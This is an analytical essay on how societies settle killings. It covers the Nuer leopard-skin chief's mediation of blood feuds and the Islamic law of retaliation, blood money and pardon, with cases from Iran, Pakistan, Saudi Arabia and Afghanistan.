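The Nuer are cattle herders who live in the swamps and grasslands along the upper Nile, in what is now South Sudan. When the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among them in the 1930s, they had no rulers and had had no courts until the colonial government introduced some. Evans-Pritchard (1940) called this "ordered anarchy" in *The Nuer*. They could settle killings through a man known as the leopard-skin chief. Despite the title, he gave no orders and had no armed followers. He came from a lineage with a sacred connection to the earth, which gave him the power to bless and curse, and he wore a leopard skin across his shoulders.

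### From the killing to the cattle

A man who had killed another Nuer hurried to the home of a leopard-skin chief. The Nuer believed that the dead man's blood had passed into the killer, who could not eat or drink until the chief let it out by making one or two cuts down his arm with a fishing spear. The killer gave the chief a steer, ram or he-goat to sacrifice. He stayed as a guest, because nobody was allowed to shed blood in the chief's homestead. The dead man's kinsmen, who had a duty to avenge him, came by from time to time to see whether the killer had left the homestead and could be speared, but they did not try very hard.

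Meanwhile neither family could eat or drink with the other, or use any dish the other had used, even in the home of someone unrelated to either. The Nuer believed that anyone who broke this ban would die. A man normally ate in every homestead of his village, so the ban soon affected neighbours who had nothing to do with the killing.

The chief waited until the dead man's family had held the mortuary ceremony and tempers had cooled a little. The book gives this wait as some weeks, while Evans-Pritchard's shorter account, *The Nuer of the Southern Sudan* (1940), gives a few months for the negotiations. The chief first found out what cattle the killer's family had and whether they would pay. They rarely refused, though they might not intend to hand over every animal. Then he asked the dead man's family to accept payment.

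Honour required the close kinsmen to refuse the cattle, and the chief expected this. He argued with them, supported by more distant relatives, who would receive none of the cattle and so could recommend accepting them without seeming greedy. If the kinsmen still refused, the chief might rub ashes on the back of an ox and declare that many of them would die seeking revenge and that their spears would miss. He then raised his own spear to kill the ox. One of the family would seize his arm and cry, "No! Do not kill your ox. It is finished." The kinsmen then announced that they were accepting the cattle only to honour the chief.

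In theory the price for a killing was forty to fifty head of cattle. The chief took the animals to the dead man's home, since the killer's relatives would not have dared to go with him. Once they had paid about twenty, he performed the ceremonies of atonement, and they could move about without expecting an ambush. The rest of the debt could take years to pay, and the dead man's family often seized the last animals from the pasture. If each side had lost a man, both still had to pay, perhaps twenty cattle each.

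The dead man's kinsmen shared some of the cattle and used others to marry a wife in his name, so that he would have heirs. They prayed that she would bear a son to avenge him, and promised his ghost that they would one day avenge him properly. The chief told everyone that the feud was over, but the Nuer said a feud never ends. Close relatives of the killer and the dead man avoided each other for years, especially at dances, where an accidental knock could start a fight.

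### What the chief had instead of force

Sanctuary kept the killer alive while the chief negotiated. Without it, the dead man's kinsmen might have taken revenge in the first few days, and the chief would have had two deaths to settle. The ban on shared food kept the families apart but made the quarrel a nuisance for everyone around them. Only payment and sacrifice could lift the ban.

The threatened curse let proud men accept cattle without looking like cowards, as Æthelberht's fixed prices may have done in Kent. Evans-Pritchard did not think fear of the curse made people settle. He never saw a chief use it, and he compared the procedure to a game in which everyone knew when to stand firm and when to give way. However, he attended only one discussion between a chief and a dead man's family, in what he called unusual circumstances, so his account of the ox and the raised spear comes from what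 Nuer men told him.

The chief was also fairly neutral. Each Nuer tribe had a dominant clan, and quarrels between parts of the tribe were quarrels between branches of that clan, but in most areas the leopard-skin chiefs belonged to other clans. They also had little to gain from a settlement. A chief received two animals, but he had to give one to a kinsman who assisted him, and people expected him to contribute a cow to the killer's payment. He had also fed the killer for weeks.

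Mediation among the Nuer still needed the threat of force behind it. Evans-Pritchard wrote that "the club and the spear are the sanctions of rights". The Nuer could recite the compensation due for injuries, including ten cattle for an eye or a broken leg and two for a girl's broken teeth. But Evans-Pritchard never recorded anyone receiving such a payment, except through a government court. An adulterer owed five cows and an ox, but husbands very seldom got them. During a year among the Nuer, Evans-Pritchard never heard anyone bring a case before a chief or a council of elders.

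A Nuer man's relatives would fight for him only if they thought he was in the right, so force did not simply favour the strong. But a man from a weak lineage had little chance of redress even when he was right. The leopard-skin chief could help end a dispute, but he could not make a strong family pay a weak one.

### Neighbours and strangers

A Nuer tribe could have more than 30,000 members. It was divided into large primary sections, which were divided into smaller secondary sections and then into tertiary sections of several villages each. According to Evans-Pritchard, a settlement became less likely as the distance between the two sides grew.

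| Relation between killer and victim | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Close paternal relatives | Quick settlement, for about twenty cattle |
| Same village or nearby villages | Quick settlement, often beginning with one cow paid at once |
| Different tertiary sections | Sometimes a long feud, but people generally tried to end it |
| Different secondary sections | Little pressure to accept mediation, and little chance of revenge except in a general fight |
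| Different primary sections | Compensation due in principle, but people felt little need to pay it |
| Different tribes | No compensation, only war |

In a small community, the same people might have to give and receive the cattle. If a man killed his cousin, his father's brothers, who would normally have helped him pay, were also the family he had to compensate. Villagers told the ghost of a murdered neighbour that they could not avenge him, because if kinsmen and neighbours kept killing each other nobody would be left alive. When a man speared someone from a nearby village, his own village sent the wounded man's family the spear to treat with magic and a sheep to sacrifice. After this courtesy, the family was more willing to accept cattle if the wounded man died.

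People in distant sections seldom met, so an unsettled feud caused them little trouble. Many of the deaths between them came from large fights, which left several families on each side with someone to avenge. The chief's rituals could not overcome these obstacles to a settlement. He might run between two lines of warriors and hoe up the earth to stop a battle, but Evans-Pritchard thought this worked only when the men were close neighbours who did not want to kill each other.

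### Divided loyalties and the prisoner's dilemma

In *The Peace in the Feud*, a radio lecture based on Evans-Pritchard's books, the anthropologist Max Gluckman (1955) used the Nuer to develop a general theory that a society's customs first divide people and then reunite them. A Nuer man had to marry outside his own clan, so his mother, his wife and his wife's brothers all belonged to other clans. Members of one clan also lived scattered among many villages. If a man's kinsmen began a feud with his wife's family, he risked losing people he depended on. Men with divided loyalties had good reason to press for a settlement, as did the Ifugao who were related to both sides of a quarrel.

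Some of Evans-Pritchard's evidence supports this. Nuer men told him that a feud was unlikely between groups that had often intermarried. The rules of revenge also protected some of the killer's relatives through women. The avengers could kill his close paternal kinsmen, but not the sons of his mother's brother, mother's sister or father's sister.

In the 1980s Robert Bates and other political scientists used the prisoner's dilemma to explain Nuer peacemaking. The dead man's family might take the cattle and then kill the killer anyway. The killer's family might promise forty cattle, wait until they were safe and hand over ten. Suppose each family gets 3 from a settlement that both keep and 1 from a feud. If only one of them cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each family does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1.

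The leopard-skin chief made cheating harder. He checked that the cattle existed before he approached the dead man's family, and he delivered the cattle himself. Because the killer's family paid in instalments, neither side had to trust the other with everything at once. If a family would not listen to him, his threat might be only that he would not listen when they needed his help.

That warning worked only on people who expected to need him again. In the example, a family that cheats gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later dispute if nobody ever trusts it again. The family no longer gains overall from cheating once each dispute has at least a one-in-three chance of leading to another, because it can then expect at least half a further dispute on average, and so a loss of at least 1. Neighbours would be well above that level, while families from distant sections might be below it.

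Gluckman's theory and the game both predict what Evans-Pritchard reported, that neighbours settle and strangers do not, so his observations can't show whether neighbours settled because they had relatives on the other side or because they expected to keep dealing with each other. The game also leaves out shame, which made accepting cattle hard even for a family that wanted peace.

### Does intermarriage bring peace?

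Keith and Charlotte Otterbein compared fifty societies in 1965 and found that feuding was most likely where related men stayed together after marriage and brought in wives from other groups. These men had in-laws among their potential enemies, which should reduce feuding if divided loyalties restrain violence, but they also lived beside the brothers and cousins who would join them in a fight. Nuer villages were more mixed. Members of the lineage that gave a village its name were often a small part of its population and lived alongside in-laws and maternal relatives.

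Grueter and White (2014), in *On the emergence of large-scale human social integration*, used a standard sample of 186 mostly pre-industrial societies to test whether ratings of how often people married outside their community predicted less war between communities of the same society. Intermarriage had no explanatory power, while trade had a nearly significant effect. They also report that Kang (1979) found no sign that marrying out reduced feuding, but that Kelly (2000) found warfare among foragers was relatively rare when more than 60 percent of marriages were between local communities.

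These studies measured how often people fought, whereas Gluckman was mainly explaining why they stopped. Communities that have fought may also arrange marriages to make peace, which would hide any calming effect. But the claim that intermarriage generally prevents violence has little support.

In a segmentary lineage society, people trace descent through one line, male or female, and small lineages form part of larger ones. Two neighbouring lineages may fight each other, but they unite against a more distant one. For example, when the Leng and Nyarkwac sections of the Nuer's Lou tribe fought, all the villages in each section joined in.

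Moscona, Nunn and Robinson (2020), in *Segmentary Lineage Organization and Conflict in Sub-Saharan Africa*, used published ethnographies to classify 145 African ethnic groups, 74 of which had segmentary lineages. They then counted violent events in each group's traditional territory from 1997 to 2014. They found about twice as many deadly incidents among the segmentary groups, after allowing for country, geography and historical differences such as political centralization.

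To check whether some other difference was responsible, they also compared 68 pairs of neighbouring groups in which only one had segmentary lineages. They divided the land near each border into 10-by-10-kilometre squares. There was more violence on the segmentary group's side, although the effect was smaller than in the first comparison, perhaps partly because people from both groups live near the border.

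Segmentary societies differed most from others in the kind of violence that a feud produces. Moscona and colleagues counted an incident as retaliatory if the same parties had fought within the previous month. Their estimates imply that segmentary groups had about five times as many retaliatory incidents as other groups, but only 2.7 times as many non-retaliatory ones. The gap also grew with the number of deaths. Conflicts lasted longer in segmentary societies, but the evidence that more of them started there was weaker.

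This is good evidence that obligations to kin can turn small disputes into large ones. It is less useful for judging the leopard-skin chief, because the study did not measure mediation and many of the events were part of modern civil wars. The researchers also usually knew where an incident happened but not the ethnicity of those involved. Still, violence within local groups was also more common in segmentary societies, so any peace from divided loyalties did not cancel out the effect of kin joining disputes. The researchers found no clear effect of segmentary lineages where a group's territory contained a capital city, which they attribute to stronger national institutions there.

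### What Evans-Pritchard could see

The Anglo-Egyptian government of Sudan asked Evans-Pritchard to study the Nuer and paid for most of the work. Its troops had broken Nuer resistance in operations between 1928 and 1930. While he was in one cattle camp, the government seized hostages to make the people hand over two prophets. The people complained to him mainly that the hostages came from the wrong lineages. Under the rules of a feud, only the prophets' lineages should have been liable.

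Critics have objected that Evans-Pritchard presented a recently conquered people as a stable, self-regulating system. The prophets, whom the Nuer believed to be possessed by sky spirits, had been the most influential people in the country. By the time he arrived, the government had killed, imprisoned or exiled several of them, and others were in hiding. He reported this openly, but it means he saw Nuer society after it had lost its strongest leaders.

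Some prophets had begun to settle disputes. Tribes did not normally pay each other compensation for killings, but the Lou and Gaajok were said to have done so for a time because of the influence of Gwek, a prophet whom government forces killed in 1928. A man with a larger following could therefore sometimes arrange payments that a leopard-skin chief could not.

Evans-Pritchard may also have underestimated the leopard-skin chiefs. Another anthropologist, P. J. Greuel, argued in 1971 that a chief had real political power because he could rally the many people who wanted peace against the few who wanted revenge. This disagreement is partly about words, since Evans-Pritchard also thought community opinion made settlements possible. But an outsider who watched one negotiation could easily have missed how a chief built support beforehand.

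### Courts, guns and civil war

From the 1920s, British officials insisted that Nuer take their grievances to courts under government-appointed chiefs. These chiefs were usually influential elders rather than leopard-skin chiefs. In *Making Order Out of Disorder*, a report on customary authority across South Sudan, Leonardi (2019) explains that the colonial government gave such chiefs armed police as well as courts. In 1935 the chiefs' courts in the Western Nuer district heard 3,874 cases. People who had rarely been able to get compensation from a distant or powerful opponent now had officials to help them collect it.

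The anthropologist Sharon Hutchinson, who began fieldwork among the Nuer in the 1980s, described how guns and civil war changed the meaning of a killing. A man who killed with a spear usually knew it and could go to be cleansed of the blood. In a gunfight, often nobody knew whose bullet had killed whom, so it was unclear who needed cleansing or which family owed cattle. Automatic rifles spread widely in the 1990s, and many more people died than families could compensate for.

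Military leaders also had reason to weaken the old beliefs, since men who feared that killing brought deadly pollution might be reluctant to fight. They told their soldiers that killing in a "government war" did not bring this pollution. In the 1990s the rebel commander Riek Machar had Nuer law written down in what people called the White Book. It set compensation for killing with a gun at twice that for killing with a spear, to discourage the use of guns in local disputes. Machar relied on armed men to enforce it.

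Many Nuer continued to fear the pollution. In 2010 Nyachol, a woman in the Western Nuer area, announced that a divinity, Maani, had possessed her. She offered to cleanse people who had killed, and she insisted that her followers obey customary law, including the rulings of government-appointed chiefs. She also sent armed men to raid neighbouring communities in 2012 and 2013. After civil war broke out in December 2013, she raised fighters for the opposition. Her offer of cleansing helped her recruit young men for war, whereas leopard-skin chiefs had used ritual cleansing to help end feuds.

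Chiefs' courts now handle the vast majority of legal cases in South Sudan, but Leonardi reports that without government support they have limited power to enforce their decisions or resolve local conflicts. Chiefs blame guns, displacement and disrespectful young men for their loss of authority. Chiefs made similar complaints in the 1930s and 1940s, when young men began to earn their own wages, so the complaints alone are weak evidence of a recent decline. Rebel armies have also appointed some chiefs directly and relied on others for supplies and conscripts, which makes it harder for a chief to act as a neutral mediator.

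## Retaliation, blood money and pardon in Islamic law

Islamic law, like Nuer custom, lets a victim's family choose between retaliation and payment, and it gives them a court that can enforce their choice. A Nuer leopard-skin chief could plead with a dead man's kinsmen to accept cattle but could not make the killer's family pay. Qisas is the right of a victim, or a victim's heirs, to demand retaliation equal to the injury. Diya is the payment owed for killing or wounding, or accepted in place of qisas. The heirs can also pardon the killer and take nothing.

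### Tribal revenge and the Quran

Among the Bedouin of Arabia before Islam, rights and duties belonged to the group. According to the Abdorrahman Boroumand Foundation's *Lex Talionis* (2017), a tribe's sheikh could arbitrate but could not punish. A victim's relatives took revenge on the killer or on his fellow tribesmen. Pascoe's *Is Diya a Form of Clemency?* (2016) quotes a scholar's remark that each killing led to another, so nobody could estimate how many people would die. The tribes already used blood money, often paid from a common fund, but the victim's relatives could still take revenge if the killer's side did not pay.

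Quran 2:178 prescribes qisas for murder: a free man for a free man, a slave for a slave, a woman for a woman. Muslim commentators explained this list as a response to powerful tribes that had demanded a free man's life for a slave's and a man's life for a woman's. If the victim's heir remits part of the claim, the heir should pursue the rest fairly and the killer should pay it properly. The verse calls this a relief and a mercy from God, and threatens painful punishment for anyone who transgresses afterwards. Commentators applied the threat to families who accepted the money and then killed the killer. Cheating of this kind could also ruin a blood-money settlement among the Nuer.

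The next verse says that there is life in retaliation. One traditional explanation is deterrence, since a man who expects to die for a killing will spare his enemy and so save both their lives. Another is that retaliation is limited to the killer, which spares his relatives.

Quran 5:45 describes the law that God gave the Israelites, a life for a life and an eye for an eye, and most jurists held that this law also bound Muslims. The verse adds that if anyone gives up the right to retaliate as charity, "it is an expiation for him", in the translation that Asif uses in *An introduction to sharia law and the death penalty*. The biblical formula does not include this provision, and the book of Numbers forbids accepting payment to spare a murderer's life.

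These verses kept the family's claim and the custom of blood money, but they changed who could be killed in retaliation and made forgiveness an act of piety. A kinsman who accepted camels as blood money could say he was obeying God, much as a Kentish family could cite the king's tariff.

### What the heirs can claim

Classical jurists sorted crimes by their punishments. Theft, robbery and a few other offences carried fixed penalties that neither the victim nor the ruler could waive. The judge chose the penalty for many lesser wrongs. Killing and wounding fell under qisas (retaliation), which allowed a family to forgive a murderer.

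The heirs' options depend first on the type of killing. The table gives the scheme that most Sunni jurists followed.

| Killing | Example | Heirs' options | Who pays any diya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Stabbing an enemy | Retaliation, payment or free pardon | The killer |
| Quasi-intentional | A deliberate blow that would not normally kill | A heavier diya or free pardon | The killer's group |
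| Accidental | An arrow shot at an animal hits a person | Diya or free pardon | The killer's group |

The Maliki school, one of the four Sunni schools of law, had no category between intentional and accidental killing and treated most fatal assaults as intentional. For accidental killing, Quran 4:92 requires the killer to free a believing slave in addition to paying blood money.

The group that paid was usually the killer's male relatives, but it could also be soldiers on the same army register or members of the same craft. In one version that Pascoe quotes, they paid in three yearly instalments, and no member owed more than 3 or 4 dirhams in all. The Hanafi school set the full diya at 10,000 silver dirhams, so even at 4 dirhams each, it took 2,500 people to pay for one death. This collective liability worked like accident insurance and did not cover murderers, who had to pay the diya themselves.

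The second step is proof, and retaliation normally required a confession or two male eyewitnesses. If there were grounds for suspicion, most schools also let the victim's relatives establish guilt by swearing fifty oaths, and Iran still allows this. The procedure returns some of the power to decide guilt to the people who want revenge. If the proof fell short, a judge could still impose a lesser punishment.

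Once a court has established an intentional killing, the victim's heirs decide whether the killer is executed. The Hanafis and Malikis held that the heirs were entitled only to retaliation or pardon, so they could receive blood money (diya) only if the killer agreed. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools let the heirs demand diya without his consent. Jurists also disagreed about what happens when the heirs are divided. If a murdered man leaves three sons and two of them pardon the killer, most Sunni jurists hold that the killer lives and the third son can claim only his share of the diya. Under the Shi'i law that Iran follows, the third son can still have the killer executed if he pays for his brothers' shares.

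### The price of a life

The classical diya for a free Muslim man was a hundred camels. A Shi'i manual, *Rules of Blood Money (Diyat)*, specifies camels that have entered their sixth year, and lists two hundred cows or a thousand sheep among the alternatives.

All four Sunni schools set the blood money (diya) for a woman at half that for a man. The Hanafis set the same amount for a protected non-Muslim as for a Muslim, while the Malikis set it at half and the Shafi'is at a third. Most jurists allowed a man to be executed in retaliation for killing a woman, but generally only the Hanafis allowed a Muslim to be executed for murdering a non-Muslim. In Iran, a murdered woman's heirs can have a male killer executed only after they pay his side half of a man's diya. Poor heirs may be unable to afford this, which gives the killer less reason to offer them money.

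The law sets diya for a woman at half the sum for a man and has never tied the payment to earnings. The family of a woman who supported her parents and children therefore receives half as much as the family of an unemployed man. *Victim–Perpetrator Reconciliation Agreements* (Pascoe and Miao, 2017) records the usual defence of the unequal sums, which is that diya is mainly compensation and that in the early Islamic era a household lost more income when a man died than when a woman did.

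Iran has abandoned some of these distinctions. J. Nouraei & M. Mostafavi Law Offices' *Diya (blood money) applicable in the current Iranian year 1404* (2025) notes that Muslims and non-Muslims now receive equal diya, as do men and women under traffic insurance. The payment still rises by a third for offences during the four months of the old Arabian truce, when the Prophet forbade fighting.

### The state's court and the family's decision

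Pascoe and Miao count thirteen countries that use the death penalty and have made these principles part of their criminal law. The police investigate and a court tries the accused. If the court convicts him of intentional murder, the victim's heirs decide whether he is executed. The state carries out or supervises any execution, so under Weber's definition it still holds its monopoly on violence. But in several of these countries, including Iran, Saudi Arabia and Yemen, the head of state cannot pardon a murderer if the victim's heirs want him executed.

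Lawyers disagree about whether the heirs' pardon satisfies human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives anyone sentenced to death the right to seek pardon or commutation. Mary Duncan argued in 1998 that Saudi Arabia met this standard, because a condemned person could ask the victim's family for a pardon. Pascoe disagrees, because relatives don't have to meet the standards expected of a public official, and their bargain resembles the settlement of a civil claim as much as an act of mercy. If he is right, a state that offers the condemned no other appeal for mercy may be violating the covenant.

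In an interview with Jadaliyya, the legal anthropologist Arzoo Osanloo said Iranian officials had told her that the victim's family should hold the claim because it had suffered the loss. In their view, the state's own interest was to keep retaliation from going beyond the killer. In the United States, where Osanloo had practised law, murder is primarily a crime against the state, and victims' families have at most some influence on the sentence.

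The state can also punish the killer on the public's behalf after the family has settled. Pascoe and Miao found that these punishments varied widely under the laws in force when they wrote.

| Country | Punishment after a settlement |
|---|---|
| Libya | Life imprisonment |
| Yemen | Up to 15 years |
| Sudan | Up to 10 years and a fine |
| Iran | 3 to 10 years |
| Most northern Nigerian states | One year and 100 lashes |
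| Saudi Arabia | Usually reported as five years or less |
| Pakistan | Up to 14 years, life or even death, but courts seldom used these powers |

In Libya, a killer who reaches a settlement avoids execution but still goes to prison. In Pakistan, a settlement could spare him prison as well, so the wealthy had much more to gain from paying.

### Bargaining over an execution

A death sentence gives the heirs a claim on the killer's life, which he must buy back, like the eye in Miller's bargain. In that bargain, as in claims for wergild, the victim's side had to carry out its own threat, but the state carries out a death sentence. This helps weaker families, because a widow with no brothers can threaten the killer as credibly as a powerful clan can.

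Whether a killer is spared can depend on how much money his family can raise, and the amount they pay can depend on how badly the victim's heirs need it. Suppose the heirs would accept as little as 3 billion tomans (the everyday unit of Iranian money) rather than have the killer executed, and his family can raise up to 20 billion. Both sides prefer any sum in between to an execution. Heirs who are in debt and have children to feed may settle for 4 billion, while heirs with a comfortable income might wait and get 15 billion. But if the killer's family can raise only 2 billion, he is executed for the same crime.

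A rich killer can also lower the price by frightening the heirs or having powerful people pressure them. The court's protection of their choice does little for them if they must go on living near his relatives. A family that wants the killer executed may accept payment instead because it needs the money.

Bargains can also fail when both sides would have preferred a deal. The heirs don't know how much money the prisoner's family can raise, and the family has reason to plead poverty. If the heirs ask for too much and hold to it, the prisoner dies and they get no money.

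Mai Sato, the UN special rapporteur on human rights in Iran, recommended in 2025 that the government set an upper limit on diya until it abolished the system. A limit would save some prisoners, because heirs who would accept 2 billion tomans could no longer hold out for 6 billion. But it could also lead to the execution of others, because heirs could still refuse to settle. If a family would pardon a killer for 6 billion but not for 2 billion, and he could pay 6 billion, a limit of 2 billion would lead to his execution.

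### Iran's executions and pardons

Iran carried out at least 747 qisas executions in 2025, according to *Executions for Murder Charges in 2025* (2026) by Iran Human Rights, a monitoring organisation based in Norway. This was more than a fifth of all the qisas executions the group had recorded since 2010. It also recorded 566 cases in which families spared the killer, with or without payment, down from 649 in 2024 and 857 in 2023. For the first time since the group began counting pardons in 2015, it recorded more qisas executions than pardons.

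These figures don't show what share of families forgive. The authorities announced fewer than 7 percent of the qisas executions, and Iran Human Rights learned of the others through its own contacts. It knows of pardons mainly from the Iranian press and thinks the true number may be several times higher. The apparent fall in pardons may partly reflect poorer reporting during the war with Israel in 2025, although the group also blames the worsening economy. Iran Human Rights counted at least 1,639 executions for all crimes in 2025, up from 975 the year before. AvaToday reports Amnesty International's figure for 2025 as 2,159.

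The head of Iran's judiciary sets an official diya every March. For a Muslim man it was 1.6 billion tomans from March 2025 and 2.1 billion, or about €10,700, from March 2026. In murder cases the official rate is only a guide, and heirs may ask for any amount. Azad Shushtari killed someone in a street fight without planning to, and the heirs wanted 6 billion tomans. Over several years his family raised 4 billion, almost twice the official rate, but the state hanged him in Mashhad on 4 June 2026. Iran Human Rights reported that the same sum had saved Mona Shojaei three months earlier, after she had spent nine years in prison for killing her husband.

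Iran Human Rights reports three cases in which the heirs demanded even more. The heirs in Sajad Farhadpour's case asked for 30 billion tomans, and the state hanged him when he could not raise the money. In Mozafar Rahman Panah's case, villagers persuaded the heirs to reduce their demand from 10 billion to 7 billion, and elders then got it down to 5 billion, but his family could not afford even that. The state also executed Shamseddin Afshari, who lived in rented housing and owned only a vehicle. His victim's family had asked for 10 billion.

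Raising the money that heirs demand does not always prevent an execution. Donors raised the full 5 billion tomans that heirs had agreed to accept for Reza Karami's life, but the heirs refused it at the last moment and the state hanged him in February 2026, according to Iran Human Rights. A promise to pardon is evidently not binding until the heirs complete the pardon.

These choices arise more often than they need to because Iranian law doesn't grade murder by degree. A man who kills in a sudden brawl faces the same sentence as one who planned the killing. The evidence may also be doubtful, and a family that believes a wrongful verdict can't correct it by deciding on mercy. Shamseddin Fazli swore in court that he was innocent, but witnesses testified that he had stabbed the victim. Sources told Iran Human Rights that he had been trying to separate two men when someone stabbed one of them,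 and that the police arrested him because he stayed with the injured man. The state hanged him in Tabriz in April 2025, when he was 27.

### Forgiveness work

Osanloo spent ten years studying how Iranian families reach these decisions. For *Forgiveness Work* (2020), she interviewed the people involved and observed more than eighty murder trials. When Iran revised its penal and procedural codes between 2012 and 2015, it required judges to encourage forgiveness as far as they could while remaining impartial. But the codes did not specify how to bring about a reconciliation, and social workers, community elders, athletes, mystics and actors took on much of the work.

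In July 2014 Osanloo travelled with social workers and a theatre company to Siah Kal, a town of about 15,000 people in northern Iran. Hamid Ahmadi had been sixteen when a young man called Suleiman died of a stab wound in a street fight. The Supreme Court overturned Hamid's first conviction for the killing because the witnesses' testimony was uncertain, but he was convicted again at a second trial. He said his confession had been coerced. The social workers believed that Suleiman's mother had the most influence on her family's decision and that she was willing to talk.

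Hamid's sister had seen a video of a play about teenagers facing execution and arranged a performance in the town. She chose Ramadan, when the authorities usually suspend executions and Muslims pay particular attention to mercy. The director hoped the play would influence the neighbours as well as the family. In a town where people knew one another, the neighbours' opinion affected a family's honour, and the actors wanted to use this social pressure to make retaliation seem dishonourable. Among the Nuer, by contrast, honour had required close kinsmen to refuse the cattle at first.

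Their work is good evidence that a legal right to retaliate can coexist with a strong culture of forgiveness. It doesn't show how often such efforts succeed, because Osanloo followed people who had dedicated themselves to forgiveness. The pressure is also not entirely gentle, since a bereaved mother who wanted the sentence carried out would have had to defend her decision to a town that had just watched a play against it.

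Heirs who choose execution must attend it, as Odabaei (2022) notes in a review of Osanloo's book, and Iranian officials encourage them to carry it out themselves. This may lead some families to forgive at the gallows and may leave others with the memory of having killed someone.

### Pakistan, where killer and heirs may be one family

The criminal code that Pakistan inherited from British rule treated murder as a crime against the state, and the victim's heirs could not forgive it. In 1989 the Supreme Court's Islamic law bench held that this conflicted with Islam. The government issued the Qisas and Diyat Ordinance in 1990, which let heirs waive retaliation without payment or settle for money. Parliament made its rules permanent in 1997. Pakistan's Finance Division (2025) set the official diya for 2025–26 at 9,828,670 rupees, the price of 30,630 grams of silver, which is close to the weight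 of the 10,000 dirhams in Hanafi law.

Two well-known cases show how wealth and power could help a defendant go free under these rules. In 2011 Raymond Davis, a CIA contractor, shot two men dead in Lahore. Their heirs pardoned him for about $2.4 million, and he left the country. The heirs' lawyer said officials had forced them to sign. In 2012 Shahrukh Jatoi, from a rich landowning family, killed a student, Shahzeb Khan, in Karachi. A court sentenced Jatoi to death under an anti-terrorism law that does not let heirs forgive the crime. Khan's parents still pardoned him, and the Supreme Court acquitted him in 2022.

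In an honour killing, people kill a relative, usually a woman, because they believe her conduct has disgraced the family. If a brother kills his sister, their parents are often her heirs. The threat of execution gives heirs power over a stranger, but these parents do not want to use it, because they would lose a son as well as a daughter, and they may have approved of the killing. The ordinance also ruled out retaliation against a man who killed his own child, or his wife if their child was one of her heirs.

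Parliament later set a minimum of ten years in prison for honour killings that the victim's heirs had forgiven. Pascoe and Miao found that courts seldom used their power to impose a sentence after a settlement, and that many killers went free. A 2016 amendment required life imprisonment even when relatives pardon the killer, so their pardon now prevents only execution.

Parliament passed the amendment three months after Muhammad Waseem killed his sister Qandeel Baloch, a social media celebrity, and told reporters that she had dishonoured the family. Their father at first demanded punishment, but the parents later asked the court to forgive their son. The trial court sentenced him to life imprisonment in 2019. The Lahore High Court rejected his confession as evidence and acquitted him in 2022, after the parents had pardoned him and witnesses had withdrawn their statements.

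The new law did not apply to Baloch's death, which came before it, but her case shows a weakness that remains. Prosecutors must prove that honour was the motive. If the family says the quarrel was about money, the killer may escape the mandatory sentence, and a pardon can again set him free. Although relatives can no longer fully pardon an honour killing, the state still depends on them for evidence, and they can refuse to testify.

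### Saudi Arabia and the price of a pardon

Saudi judges apply mainly Hanbali law. If one of the victim's heirs is a child, they normally delay the execution until the child is old enough to choose. A prisoner may therefore spend many years under a death sentence while his relatives negotiate.

Tribal custom shapes these negotiations. The killer's relatives ask sheikhs and other respected men to visit the heirs and appeal for a pardon. The heirs can then grant it out of respect for the visitors, much as Nuer kinsmen claimed to accept cattle only to honour the chief. The killer's tribe often helps pay the blood money, and wealthy donors and strangers also contribute.

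Hands Off Cain's *Saudi Arabia Triples Blood Money* (2011) reports that the official diya rose that year to 400,000 riyals, about $107,000, for premeditated murder and 300,000 for accidental death. The payment for a woman's death was still half that for a man's. Private settlements can be many times larger. Abdul Rahim, a driver from the Indian state of Kerala, was sentenced to death over the 2006 death of a disabled boy in his care. He said it had been an accident. In 2024 people in Kerala and Indians abroad raised the 15 million riyals that the boy's family had demanded, fifty times the official payment for an accidental death. The court lifted the death sentence and in 2025 gave him twenty years in prison on the public's behalf, including the nineteen he had already served.

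When a tribe or the public pays, the killer may lose little of his own money, which weakens the deterrent for him. The practice also favours people who have a large tribe or public sympathy. A migrant worker whose case attracts no attention may have nobody to raise even the official amount.

Saudi heirs may also have to decide whether to pardon a killer backed by the state. Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's Istanbul consulate in 2018. His sons announced in 2020 that they had forgiven the killers, and a Saudi court replaced five death sentences with twenty-year prison terms. At least one son lived in the kingdom, and the *Washington Post* had reported that the government gave Khashoggi's children houses and monthly payments. The family denied making a financial settlement. Outsiders can't tell how freely the sons chose, but a system that relies on the heirs'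 consent is less trustworthy when their own government has an interest in their decision.

### Afghanistan's public executions

The Taliban, who returned to power in Afghanistan in August 2021, had carried out twelve public executions by the spring of 2026, all for murder. Dawn reported that they executed four men on one day in 2025, the most since their return. Two more executions followed that autumn. UNAMA, the United Nations mission in the country, reports in its *Update on the human rights situation in Afghanistan* (2026) that a relative of the victims shot the condemned man each time. The Supreme Court said that three levels of courts had reviewed both sentences and that the Taliban's leader had approved them.

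The second of these executions took place on 2 December 2025 in a stadium in the eastern city of Khost. The man had been convicted of murdering thirteen members of one family, including nine children and their mother. According to the Associated Press' *Afghanistan’s Taliban rulers carry out public execution in sports stadium* (2025), the court said it had offered the relatives the chance to forgive and reconcile, but they had asked for death. Local sources told Amu TV that officials asked a thirteen-year-old boy from the family whether he would pardon the man, and that the boy refused and shot him. A Taliban spokesman put the crowd at about 80,000.

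Richard Bennett, the UN special rapporteur on human rights in Afghanistan, called the execution a gross violation of human rights and "incompatible with Islamic law", Amu TV reported. Asif argues more generally that the Quran permits execution for murder but prefers mercy, and that Islamic law demands fair trials, which many of the states that now execute people in its name do not provide. Even if the heirs' right to retaliate comes from the Quran itself, as defenders of qisas can argue, that does not explain why a child should have to make the choice or fire the gun.

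Executions are only a small part of how Taliban courts deal with killings. Between October and December 2025 the Supreme Court announced that courts had mediated twenty cases of killing, some of which could have led to qisas. There were two public executions in the same period. The Taliban's figures for 2025, reported by UNAMA, include six people punished by qisas and about 54,956 cases of all kinds settled by reconciliation. The larger figure includes civil disputes, so it is weak evidence of how often families pardon murderers.

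Officials in Afghanistan and Iran urge the victim's heirs to forgive but leave the final decision to the heirs. This can turn a condemned man's relatives against the family that asked for his death rather than against the state. Ahmad Hashami killed his brother-in-law during a fight in north-western Iran in 2023, and the state hanged him in September 2025. Hashami's brother then went to a supermarket belonging to the victim's family and killed two of the victim's relatives.

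## The state monopoly on violence and the decline of homicide in Europe

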